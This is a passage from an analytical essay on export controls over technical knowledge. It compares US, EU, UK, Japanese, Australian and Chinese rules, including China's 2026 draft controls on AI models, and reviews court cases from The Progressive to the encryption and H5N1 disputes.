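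The ITAR exclusion covers only accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. It is also part of the definition of public domain, which starts from published information, so it is unclear how it applies to unpublished results. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that such results may need government approval. The State Department's 2015 proposal would have settled this in researchers' favour by covering information that "arises during" fundamental research, but the current definition does not include those words.

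A project can lose the exclusion because of one contract clause. Suppose a company pays for university research on batteries under a contract that lets it veto any paper. The researchers are no longer free to publish, so their results become subject to the EAR and may need a licence, depending on the control list. The company can safely ask to check the draft for its own secrets, or to delay publication briefly while it files a patent.

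A bar on foreign staff can have the same effect. Berkeley Lab (LBNL) tells its researchers that they lose the exclusion if they accept citizenship limits on who may join the team. The EAR are slightly less strict. They treat such a bar in government-funded work as a national-security control, and the results can still qualify if the project has satisfied every such control and the researchers are free to publish. A contract clause that only reminds people to obey export law doesn't count as a control. Under either approach, the Corson panel's preferred remedy for gray areas now puts the exclusion at risk.

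Researchers can also end the exclusion themselves by deciding to keep a result secret. The control then affects only later disclosures, since a foreign postdoc may already have learned the result.

The exclusion does not cover the inputs to research. If a toolmaker gives a laboratory a controlled manual, a Chinese student may need a licence to read it, even if the laboratory will publish all its findings. The exclusion does not cover objects either, so a research group that ships a controlled sensor to a collaborator abroad needs the same licence as any other exporter.

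### New conditions on research money

As of the August 2026 update to the regulations, BIS had not changed the fundamental-research provision since 2016 or the published-information provision since April 2024. The recent changes have come mainly from the agencies that fund research. By January 2026 the Pentagon had announced new security measures for the fundamental research it funds. In *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense*, Giordano and DiEuliis (2026) welcomed these measures for recognising security and innovation as equally important. Their concern is close to Brady's, though it is about foreign influence and the loss of intellectual property rather than the KGB.

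In July 2026 the National Science Foundation replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on working with restricted entities and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The same month, the Pentagon published a list of 130 foreign institutions that it considers a risk for unauthorised technology transfer (Smith, 2026, *DOW Names 130 Foreign Institutions in Updated Tech Transfer Watch List*). By October the Pentagon had ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, and institutions were cutting ties to comply (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*).

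The export exclusions cover what researchers may share, but these measures restrict whom they work with. A scientist at a listed institution can still read American papers but may be unable to collaborate on them. If the Corson panel was right about how know-how spreads, collaboration is the more sensible target. But restricting it is in tension with NSDD-189, which rules out restrictions on the "conduct" of unclassified research, as well as its publication, unless a statute provides for them.

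The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) calls for protecting sensitive research without "unduly slowing the pace of innovation", but it also promises to attract and keep foreign talent. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) describes that promise as a departure from the previous year's security strategy, which had said that global talent undercuts American workers.

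### One result at four stages

Suppose a university group in Oregon finds a gas mixture and temperature that form the wraparound gate of an advanced transistor with fewer defects. Entry 3E905 covers this step. The group includes a postdoc from China who has no green card. The table shows how the rules apply if the project is open, if a company can veto its papers, and if an open project at the same university produces a result about a missile part.

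| Stage | Open chip project (EAR) | Chip project with a sponsor's veto (EAR) | Open missile-part project (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professor explains the result to the postdoc in the hallway | Free | Licence, with refusal likely | Unclear before publication |
| The group sends the manuscript to a reviewer in Shanghai | Free | Licence, unless the sponsor has cleared it for publication | Unclear before publication |
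| The paper appears in a journal | Free | Free | Free |
| The professor advises a foreign manufacturer | Free to repeat the paper, but new details or help may need a licence | Free to repeat the paper, but new details or help may need a licence | State Department approval, even if the advice uses only the paper |

The hallway conversation is not controlled in the open project because the result came from fundamental research and the group intends to publish it. In the project with the veto, the same conversation is a release. That rule is particularly awkward to follow because the postdoc may well have helped to discover the result.

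Once the paper is published, even the cautious Oregon chip company from the earlier example can discuss it with its Chinese engineer. But consulting usually involves more than sharing what has been published. If a manufacturer in Shanghai can't reproduce the result, the professor might look at its equipment and suggest a different pressure. That suggestion may be controlled technology because it wasn't in the paper. If the plant makes advanced chips, the professor may also need a licence for the help itself under the rule on US persons.

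### Why publication removes the control

With the veto in place, the professor can't tell one postdoc about the gas mixture on Monday. If the sponsor drops its veto and the group posts the paper on Friday, the professor can tell anyone, including the Chinese government. The information hasn't changed, and any danger it poses is presumably greater once it is online. Control under the EAR depends on whether the public can get the information, which is a poor measure of harm.

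Exempting information from control makes sense once it has been published, since a licence requirement can't make it secret again. It is harder to justify letting whoever holds the information decide whether to publish it. A chip company that can't get a licence to share its manufacturing process with one foreign employee could remove the process from control by publishing it, which would also give it to every competitor. The company almost certainly won't, because the process is valuable, so the control works largely because companies already want to keep such information secret.

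Academics have an incentive to publish because their careers depend on it, and a laboratory that commits to publishing everything also avoids much licensing work. The Corson panel would probably have approved. But the same freedom to publish applies to anyone with a powerful technology and a reason to give it away, including a company that releases an open-weight AI model. It is also unclear whether an AI system's answer counts as published when its sources were public.

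The paradox matters less if the panel was right about papers. A journal article might release the gas mixture and temperature from control, but a rival might still need years to learn how to keep the process stable. The published details would then be the part least useful without a teacher, and the controls on consulting and training would still protect the rest. But if a capable reader can reproduce the technology from the written account alone, publishing it once can undo the control entirely.

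## How other governments control the transfer of knowledge

Under the EAR, explaining a controlled process to a foreign colleague in Oregon is an export, but posting the same process online ends the control. The European Union would generally allow the explanation, and China has a rule that would punish the person who posts the process. The systems differ mainly in whether control depends on technology crossing a border, the recipient's nationality, or the recipient's ties to a foreign state.

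### The Wassenaar notes

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement start from a shared paragraph called the General Technology Note, which Global Affairs Canada reproduces in its export guide. The note covers technology "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item, the same word BIS reads narrowly in its 400 MHz example. Such technology remains controlled even when it is applied to an unlisted item, such as when a toolmaker uses a controlled high-precision cutting technique on a cheaper, unlisted machine.

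The note exempts the minimum information needed to install, operate, check or repair an item that is unlisted or already has a licence. Without this exemption, a firm licensed to sell a machine might need a second licence for the manual. The exemption doesn't cover a few kinds of repair know-how, including how to overhaul propellers designed to be quiet under water.

The note also exempts technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The patent exemption removes a burden that American firms faced in 1962, when they needed licences to file in Eastern Europe.

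A separate note covers technology "directly associated" with nuclear items. The versions in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019) and Australia's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) are nearly identical. Both exempt public information and basic research but not patent applications.

Wassenaar's definition of basic scientific research is narrower than the American definition of fundamental research. It covers only work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A university group trying to reduce defects in a transistor would struggle to meet it, although the same project, if open, can meet the American definition.

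The General Technology Note settles which information members control, but each government decides what counts as exporting it.

### The European Union

The EU's dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, controls technology when it leaves the EU. Exporting technology includes emailing it to someone outside the EU, describing it to them over the phone, or making it available to them electronically. Including technology that is only made available goes further than the American rule. If a Dutch firm gives a customer in Shanghai access to a folder of controlled drawings, the firm appears, from the regulation's wording, to have already exported them, whereas BIS would find no release until someone opened a file.

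The regulation restricts sharing technology with people inside the Union less. A Chinese engineer employed in Eindhoven can generally see a controlled recipe without a licence, because the recipe stays in the Union. Flying to China with the recipe on a laptop is an export.

Separate EU provisions cover "technical assistance", which includes advice, training and passing on working knowledge or skills. They apply when someone provides help from the EU to a person abroad, when an EU resident helps in a non-EU country, and when an EU resident helps a foreign resident who is visiting the EU temporarily. These provisions can therefore cover a visiting trainee but not an engineer who has settled in Eindhoven.

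Such assistance needs authorisation only if it relates to a listed item and the authorities have told the provider that the item may be used for weapons of mass destruction, for military purposes in an embargoed country, or as a part for military goods exported without permission. A provider who already knows of such a use must report it and wait for a decision. The rules exempt public information, basic scientific research and help for residents of certain partner countries.

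A week of face-to-face training at an ordinary foreign factory may therefore need no authorisation under these provisions, although the Bucy task force ranked training among the most effective channels of transfer. The provisions spare the EU from having to license every engineer who gives advice, but they depend on officials or the engineer knowing what the customer intends.

Suppose the Oregon university group had done its transistor research in Eindhoven, and the control list covered the new gate step. The professor could explain the result to the Chinese postdoc in the hallway without a license, even if a sponsor could veto the paper. Emailing the manuscript to a reviewer in Shanghai without a license would be harder to justify, because the paper isn't public yet and the research has a practical aim. American law would allow both without a license if the project were open. Dutch courts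 have heard a similar dispute over a manuscript on bird flu.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain applies a version of the EU's older 2009 regulation alongside its own Export Control Order 2008, and its controls on listed dual-use technology mostly apply when the technology crosses the border. The main exception is for weapons of mass destruction. A person who knows, or has been told by the government, that technology is meant for such a weapon abroad may need a licence to share it, even in a conversation inside Britain.

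The British government vets many foreign students and researchers before they arrive. The Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which the Foreign Office introduced in 2007, requires them to get a certificate for postgraduate study in certain sensitive subjects. The scheme originally concerned weapons of mass destruction, but the government added advanced conventional military technology in 2020 and extended the scheme to visiting and employed researchers in 2021. It exempts citizens of the European Economic Area and several other countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea.

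British vetting depends on nationality, as the American deemed-export rule does, but it happens at admission. Officials examine the person and the proposed research once, and the university needs a new certificate only for certain changes, such as a new research topic. This spares universities much of the monitoring that the Corson panel thought they couldn't do.

It also means that officials must predict from an application form what a student will learn over several years. They may refuse someone whose project would have been harmless, or admit someone who later moves into more sensitive work without telling anyone. British citizens don't need a certificate, whatever their ties abroad. Still, the scheme judges applicants individually, whereas the exclusion that Dutch courts rejected broadly barred Iranian students from certain subjects.

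An academic certificate is not an export licence. A student who has one may still need a licence to send controlled files home.

### Japan

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act controls transfers of listed technology abroad and transfers from residents to non-residents within the country. Before May 2022, colleagues could freely share controlled technology with a foreign national who had become a resident, which generally happened after six months in Japan or on starting a job there.

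The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry could have closed this gap by looking at passports. Instead, it extended the control to residents who are under strong foreign influence. There are three categories:

- People who work for a foreign government or foreign company under a contract that obliges them to follow its instructions, with exceptions such as cases where the Japanese employer's instructions take priority.
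- People who receive substantial financial benefits from a foreign government, generally at least a quarter of their annual income.
- People who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

These categories include Japanese citizens. A professor in Osaka who earns a third of their income from a foreign government may be unable to receive controlled technology without a licence, while a Chinese colleague with no such ties can receive it freely after settling in Japan. Under the EAR, an American professor with similar foreign income could receive it freely, but a licence might be required for a Chinese colleague with neither a green card nor protected status.

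Japan's test is closer to the concern that someone will pass the technology to a foreign state, but it is harder to apply. An employer can check nationality on a passport, whereas it has to learn about side contracts and scholarships largely from declarations and ordinary paperwork. Someone hiding a foreign salary can lie on the form. Few employers could investigate whether someone is acting on instructions, so they mainly have to respond to obvious signs or a warning from the ministry.

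Japan exempts public information and basic scientific research, roughly following the Wassenaar model. A university may need to classify its staff before sharing unpublished applied work, but not before discussing a published paper.

### Australia

Australia moved towards the American model. Its Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 already covered sending listed technology abroad by intangible means. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 added offences that took effect in September that year, with a transition period before prosecutions could begin in March 2025. They cover three activities without a permit:

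- Supplying listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia.
- Passing certain Australian-origin goods or technology from one foreign recipient to another.
- Providing services related to listed military items to foreign persons abroad.

The offences carry a maximum prison sentence of ten years. The first resembles the American deemed-export rule, the second the controls on reexports, and the third the ITAR's control on defense services. Australia deliberately made its rules similar because it wanted easier access to American military technology under AUKUS, its security partnership with the United States and the United Kingdom. The same reforms removed most permit requirements among the three partners.

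For the domestic offence, a foreign person is broadly someone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of Australia. The Act exempts citizens and permanent residents of about two dozen countries on a government list, which does not include China. A laboratory in Melbourne can therefore share a controlled file with a French colleague but may need a permit to share it with a Chinese colleague.

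Researchers objected that the new offences could interfere with ordinary collaboration, and the Australian Parliament added an exemption for fundamental research. It covers basic and applied research whose results are intended for publication or would ordinarily be published, provided no security or defence restriction prevents their disclosure. American universities face a similar problem, and the exemption is much closer to the American exclusion than to Wassenaar's.

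Under Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act 2012, authors cannot always end a control by publishing. They generally need approval to put listed military technology into the public domain. They can publish dual-use technology without approval, although the defence minister can prohibit a particular publication.

### China's catalogue

China has its own controls on know-how. Rare-earth technologies have been in its export catalogue since 2001, according to a commerce ministry statement carried by the metals-market publisher SMM. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, shows that the catalogue has two parts. The first lists technologies that may not leave China, and the longer second part lists those subject to restrictions.

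China added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries to its export controls in July 2025. CSET interprets this as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them. That interpretation fits the Bucy task force's idea that controls protect a temporary lead, with China now holding the lead.

The catalogue covered some AI before the current draft. Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022) describes a proposal to narrow an existing entry on voice and other interactive interfaces so that it covers only those for Chinese and minority languages.

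### Rare-earth know-how

In October 2025 China's commerce ministry went further with Notice No. 62, which controls know-how for mining and processing rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and many weapons. The notice relies on the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers both sending controlled items abroad and supplying them to foreign organisations and individuals. Briefing a foreign visitor in China on this know-how can therefore count as an export.

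The notice also bars Chinese citizens and organisations from giving "substantial assistance or support" to certain rare-earth activities overseas without permission, according to the translation in ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls*. This resembles the American rule on US persons who help advanced chip plants in China. Each government is trying to stop its own specialists from helping the other side catch up.

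China's Notice No. 62 exempts public information, basic scientific research and information needed for an ordinary patent application. But according to ReConnect China, a University of Vienna project, anyone who publishes controlled technology without a licence faces penalties. A Chinese engineer therefore could not escape the control by posting a separation process online, although an American could do so under the EAR. Authors in China must know whether unpublished work is controlled before they submit it.

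China suspended the notice almost immediately as part of a trade deal with Washington. The law firm Pillsbury dates the suspension from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that Beijing has extended it to 10 January 2027. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists No. 62 among the six notices covered and notes that separate technology controls remain.

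When the pause in its export controls ends, China can stop further shipments of magnets, but it cannot recover a process that an engineer lawfully taught during the pause.

### The October 2026 draft on AI

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of export-controlled technologies. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 proposed bans and 26 restrictions.

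The bans would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents built for uses such as national defence, according to Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Rong (2026), in the Chinese article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the technical thresholds for restricting other models. Any one of these would be enough:

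- Training that uses at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- At least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers in a model.
- Capabilities ranked among the world's top ten.

The third threshold is relative, so a model could become restricted or unrestricted when competing models are released. Agents have separate thresholds. One covers planning technology that can divide a task into at least 20 linked steps with specified accuracy and success rates, and another covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together. The ministry says it will remove technologies that are no longer advanced, which it will probably have to do often if it keeps these numbers.

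China's controls on restricted models depend on whether the technology itself moves from China to another country. The commerce ministry told reporters that deploying a restricted model locally overseas would be an export (CCTV News, 2026). Chinese companies could get automatic licences for lower-risk arrangements, such as deployment on their own overseas cloud. The controls would not cover use through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. They also would not cover lightweight versions that run on a user's device.

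A foreign battery company could therefore use a restricted Chinese model for research through an API, but the developer would need a licence to install the model on the company's servers. The draft controls possession of the model much more tightly than the knowledge a customer can get from it. One reason may be that the developer can cut off an API customer.

The draft also exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Rong reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would largely escape the restrictions, while the closed model ERNIE 5.0 could not use this exemption. Companies making other restricted AI technology open-source would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as nearly immediate, but they would still have to go to the government before releasing the technology.

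The public comment period closed on 15 November. As of early December 2026, the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list, so the proposed bans and licence requirements are not yet in force. The previous full revision took about a year, from the draft in December 2022 to publication in December 2023.

A temporary registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and also covers exports already under way. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. The last of these resembles what happened with Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore and then agreed to be taken over by Meta. China blocked the deal in April 2026, and Rong sees the case as an important influence on the new rules.

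DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests that prominent companies can register quickly, but an official report of two successes is weak evidence of how the system treats other companies.

### Triggers and exemptions compared

| System | Main trigger | Foreign residents | Research exemption |
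|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Technology leaves the EU; some technical assistance | Usually free to receive technology locally | Basic scientific research |
| UK | Technology leaves the country; nationality for academic vetting | Many need clearance for sensitive research | Basic research is exempt from most technology controls, but not from academic vetting |
| Japan | Technology leaves the country; non-residence or strong foreign ties | Usually free unless they have such ties; citizens face the same test | Basic scientific research |
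| Australia | Technology leaves the country; nationality or permanent residency | May need a permit, with exemptions for listed countries | Basic research, plus publishable fundamental research |
| China: rare-earth notice, suspended | Technology leaves the country or goes to a foreign recipient | Sharing with foreign individuals can count as an export | Basic scientific research |
| China: AI draft | Restricted technology moves abroad | No separate test in the ministry's explanation | Public papers and open-source material exempt; automatic licences for some joint research |

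## Court rulings on technical information

Export controls on know-how can require people to get government permission before they share information. In the United States, this requirement must comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American judges are especially hostile to "prior restraints", which are orders or licensing rules that stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. In two Dutch disputes, the main issues were instead the scope of a research exemption and the right to equal treatment.

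Court rulings on technical information establish how far a government may restrict it. They give little indication of whether a control keeps know-how from anyone, and one judge expressly refused to consider that question.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 the magazine The Progressive sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked officials to check the technical details. They replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government went to court.

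The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which is not an export law. The Act forbids anyone to disclose data on the design of atomic weapons if they have reason to believe that disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Morland said his information was already public. The government answered that public facts can become dangerous when combined, an argument similar to the Commerce Department's about the plans for the Romanian refinery.

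In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) blocked the technical parts of a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. He thought the article could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also takes a large industry and a team of resourceful scientists. As an example of a blind alley, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked a basic point about chain reactions, an error that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. When the magazine's side argued that other countries would eventually get the bomb anyway, Warren replied that time itself can be very important.

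The harm the judge identified was therefore mostly that others could build the weapon sooner. This makes the ruling unusually relevant to capabilities that accelerate other people's work, although the case concerned the most destructive weapon ever built and a statute written for it.

Warren also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights but could be corrected later, while wrongly letting it publish could result in nuclear war. This argument justifies suppressing almost anything if the feared outcome is bad enough, however unlikely. Warren was also inconsistent about the likelihood, writing in one finding that the article "could" help a country move faster and in another that it would cause direct and immediate damage.

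In June the magazine returned to court with new evidence that officials had declassified two weapons reports by mistake, and that both had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. The government conceded that one of them revealed all three concepts it was trying to protect. Warren still refused to lift the order. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports, and he held that an official error did not put them in the public domain.

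Other publications then printed the information and the government dropped its case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The order delayed Morland's article, which appeared in November 1979, by about eight months and drew much attention to its subject. No appeals court ruled on the order, so other judges don't have to follow it.

### Edler Industries and the French contract

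Edler Industries, an American aerospace firm, agreed to give a French company data and technical help with a tape-wrapping process. Edler began carrying out the contract while its export licence applications were pending, and continued after the State Department refused them. A trial court convicted both the firm and Vernon Edler. According to Judge Ely, the court fined the firm $25,000 and gave Vernon Edler a two-year sentence, suspended on condition that he spend ten weekends in jail.

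In 1978 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered a new trial but upheld the government's power to license transfers of technical data. It avoided striking down the arms rules by reading them to cover only technical data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the munitions list. If the data also had peaceful uses, the rules applied only if the exporter knew or had reason to know that the recipient intended the prohibited use. On this reading, the rules regulated the conduct of helping a foreign firm obtain military equipment, and any effect on speech was incidental.

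The decision binds federal trial courts in the western states, but its influence is wider. The State Department said in 1984 that it already followed the Edler reading in practice, and the current definition of technical data still contains the words "directly related".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), a legal opinion for the State Department, questioned the importance the court gave to the recipient's intentions. A foreign firm may have no plan to make weapons when it learns a process, but its plans can change, and by then the United States may be unable to control what it does. The Bucy task force had made the same point about promises of peaceful use. I find the objection convincing on security grounds, but accepting it would remove the main protection the court had given to exporters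 of civilian technology.

### Manuals that anyone could request

George Posey sold unclassified aircraft manuals that he generally got from the government through freedom-of-information requests. Authorities arrested him in 1987 after catching an associate at an airport with manuals bound for South Africa. The Ninth Circuit upheld his convictions in *United States of America v. George Macarthur Posey, III* (Norris, 1989).

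The government had dropped one charge under the arms-export law during the trial, after a former official testified that the Defense Department regarded such material as public domain. But a separate law against exports to apartheid South Africa had no public-domain exemption, and Posey argued that the First Amendment required one. The court disagreed, relying on Edler. It reasoned that data can be harmless or even useful at home but dangerous abroad, and that if officials could not stop the export of public data, they might have to remove it from American libraries.

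In *First amendment and ITARs*, a post to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts, Finney (1993) called this reasoning ironic because the main arms-export law already exempted public information. He was right that the fear about libraries was largely theoretical, but the holding matters for the exclusions in the EAR and the ITAR. It means that, at least in the western states, the government exempts public information by choice, and the Constitution doesn't guarantee the exemption in every case. However, Posey was shipping manuals to particular buyers, so the ruling doesn't establish that officials could have stopped him from printing them in a magazine.

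### Permission to publish and permission to transfer

The Justice Department drew this distinction most clearly in its 1981 opinion. It divided the transfers that the arms rules might cover into three groups:

- An American company agrees to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use a technology. The government may require a licence, because the information is part of a deal that it has the power to regulate.
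- A seller reveals technical data to promote a sale. The government can probably require a licence here too, because advertising has weaker protection.
- Somebody with no connection to a foreign enterprise shares data, knowing that a listener might take them abroad. A licence requirement is presumptively unconstitutional.

The Department's examples of the last group were a university lecturer and an engineer who discusses theory with foreign friends at home. It likened helping a foreign firm to "conspiracy" and informing an audience to "assembly". A person who gives a bank robber the plans of the vault as part of an agreed robbery can't claim free speech as a defence, but the author of a book about vaults usually can.

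The distinction also has practical reasons. A licence for a transfer affects one recipient and leaves the speaker free to address everybody else, whereas a licence for publication lets an official decide what the whole public may read. Readers can't easily object to losing something they have never seen. The official also has a reason to be cautious, since approving a dangerous publication would be embarrassing, while suppressing a publication would probably go unnoticed.

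Later that month, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981) applied the same analysis to a Commerce Department draft that would have required licences for the results of applied research and for some university teaching. The Justice Department doubted that a court would make a professor get a licence to teach foreign students just because the lesson might help somebody overhaul certain computer chips. It suggested that Commerce could restrict much more by punishing harmful disclosures afterwards than by requiring licences, and could offer optional advice to people who were unsure. It would still have allowed licensing in extreme cases, such as giving an adversary data with direct military applications.

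These opinions are advice within the executive branch and don't bind judges. But the Supreme Court later accepted a similar distinction in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), which upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, but left people free to say what they liked about those groups independently. A university setting doesn't protect a transfer to known recipients either, as the courts confirmed in the case of J. Reece Roth, a Tennessee professor convicted for sharing military drone data with foreign students.

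It is less clear how these rulings apply to the deemed-export rule. When the Oregon chip company shows its recipe to a Chinese engineer, it knows exactly who is receiving the information, as Edler did. But the engineer is the company's own employee and may never help a foreign enterprise. The exclusions for publication, teaching and fundamental research exempt the most sympathetic speakers from licensing, which probably makes the rule easier to defend.

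### A book and a disk

The encryption cases of the 1990s tested the distinction with software that people could both read and run. Encryption software scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. American intelligence agencies worried that its spread would make foreign communications harder to intercept, and the State Department controlled it as a munition.

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included source code for several encryption methods. The Department replied that the book was outside its controls. He then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the Department decided that the disk was a defence article.

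Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996) held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the munitions list, which left the constitutional claims. He assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was regulating it for what it did in a computer, regardless of any idea it expressed. He therefore applied a more lenient test, which the Supreme Court had used to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. Under this test, the government needs an important interest and a restriction no broader than that interest requires.

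Karn pointed out that the same software was already available abroad. Richey would not consider whether this made the control pointless, because he regarded that as a foreign-policy judgement for the president. He thought it rational to control the disk but not the book, because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. Somebody could type in or scan the printed code, so the control on the disk caused only a delay, and probably a short one. Warren had also been willing to protect a delay, but he had tried to assess its value.

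While Karn's appeal was pending, the government moved most encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. The appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether the control violated his right to free speech.

### Bernstein and Junger

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. In 1993 the State Department classified everything he had submitted, including the paper, as defence articles. After he sued, the department said it had meant only the code.

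Patel (1996), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, ruled that the licensing rules for encryption software were an unlawful prior restraint. When the controls moved to the Commerce Department, Bernstein challenged the new rules. Patel struck those down too in 1997, partly because they treated encryption more harshly than other software. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, according to a summary by the law firm Barnes Richardson, *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* (2003).

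The Ninth Circuit panel's ruling in Bernstein's case is the one people usually have in mind when they say that American courts have declared code to be speech. It stood for less than five months before the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then changed the rules before the court could decide. Bernstein challenged the remaining restrictions, and Judge Patel dismissed the case in 2003 after the government indicated that it wouldn't enforce them against the activities he described.

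Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but required a licence for the programs in electronic form. A trial judge, James Gwin, ruled against him in July 1998. Venable (1998), a brief by Karn's lawyers in Karn's case, acknowledges that Gwin expressly disagreed with Patel.

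Junger appealed, and in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which communicates to musicians. The court also accepted that the government could consider what the code does when a computer runs it. It sent the case back to the trial court because the rules had changed, without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful.

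The new rules, issued in January 2000, let people post publicly available encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government. They also made it much easier to sell ordinary encryption products abroad. The lawsuits probably contributed to this change, but so did American software companies, which were losing sales to foreign competitors. The timing makes it hard to separate their effects. The rulings left a binding decision in only four states that source code is speech, and no binding decision on whether the government could require a licence to export it.

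### Ron Fouchier's manuscript

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, led a team that altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. In 2012 the team wanted to send its revised paper to *Science*, an American journal. The Dutch government said the team needed an export licence under the EU's dual-use rules, because the paper contained technology related to a listed virus.

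Fouchier objected but applied for the licence, and the government granted it within days. *Science* published the paper that June. The medical centre went to court anyway because it wanted to know whether virologists would have to ask permission every time.

Erasmus Medical Center relied on the exemptions for public information and for basic scientific research, meaning work without a mainly practical aim. Fouchier's team regarded the work as basic because they were trying to understand how a virus becomes transmissible. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It read the exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to stop the spread of dangerous weapons, and it found that making the virus transmissible through the air was a practical aim.

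I think the court's reading is defensible but awkward for experimental science. Almost any experiment has a practical aim, in that somebody is trying to make something happen. If such an aim is enough to rule out the exemption, the exemption mainly protects theorists and observers. An American university could normally have sent the same paper without a licence.

In July 2015 the Amsterdam appeals court set the judgement aside on procedural grounds, without deciding what basic scientific research means. The government had never refused the licence, so little remained in dispute. Dutch researchers therefore have no binding ruling on whether they need a licence for such a paper.

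### The Dutch ban on Iranian students

The other Dutch dispute was about access to teaching. In 2006 the UN Security Council called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that could contribute to Iran's nuclear programme. The Netherlands responded in 2008 by barring Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and certain master's courses unless they obtained an exemption.

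A group of people of Iranian origin sued the Dutch state for discrimination. They won in the district court in 2010, the appeals court in 2011 and the Supreme Court in December 2012. The courts accepted that the state had a legitimate reason to keep nuclear knowledge from Iran. But the Security Council had left governments some choice over how to do this, so the Netherlands had to respect the right to equal treatment. A distinction based on nationality needed a strong justification, and the state had not adequately explained why it had to exclude Iranians as a group.

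The Supreme Court's judgement is final, but it applies only in the Netherlands and to a particularly blunt rule. It doesn't prevent a government from examining individual applicants, as Britain does. Nor does it affect the American deemed-export rule, which at least lets companies apply for a licence for a named employee. But if an American court ever adopted the Dutch approach, a presumption of denial based on the employee's nationality would be vulnerable to the same objection.

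### How the disputes ended

| Dispute | Outcome | Binding answer on the control? |
|---|---|---|
| The Progressive | Government gave up after others published | No |
| Edler | Appeals court read the rules narrowly and ordered a new trial | Yes, in the western states |
| Posey | Appeals court upheld the convictions | Yes, in the western states |
| Karn | Appeals court sent the case back after the rules moved | No |
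| Bernstein | Appeals court withdrew the ruling; trial judge later dismissed the case | No |
| Junger | Appeals court held that source code is speech and sent the case back | Only on whether code is speech |
| Fouchier | Appeals court set the judgement aside on procedural grounds | No |
| Iranian students | Supreme Court ruled against the state | Yes, in the Netherlands |

Four of these eight disputes ended with no binding answer, and Junger got only a partial one. In most of them, the government dropped the case, loosened the rule or granted the licence before a higher court could define its powers. This was often a good result for the person who had sued, but it left officials free to try similar controls on the next technology, and the next person to challenge them had to start almost from the beginning.

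Courts ruled clearly in favour of controls in the cases of Edler and Posey, who dealt privately with foreign buyers. Disputes over open publication mostly stayed unresolved, and these are the most similar to the release of an open-weight AI model.

### Are model weights speech?

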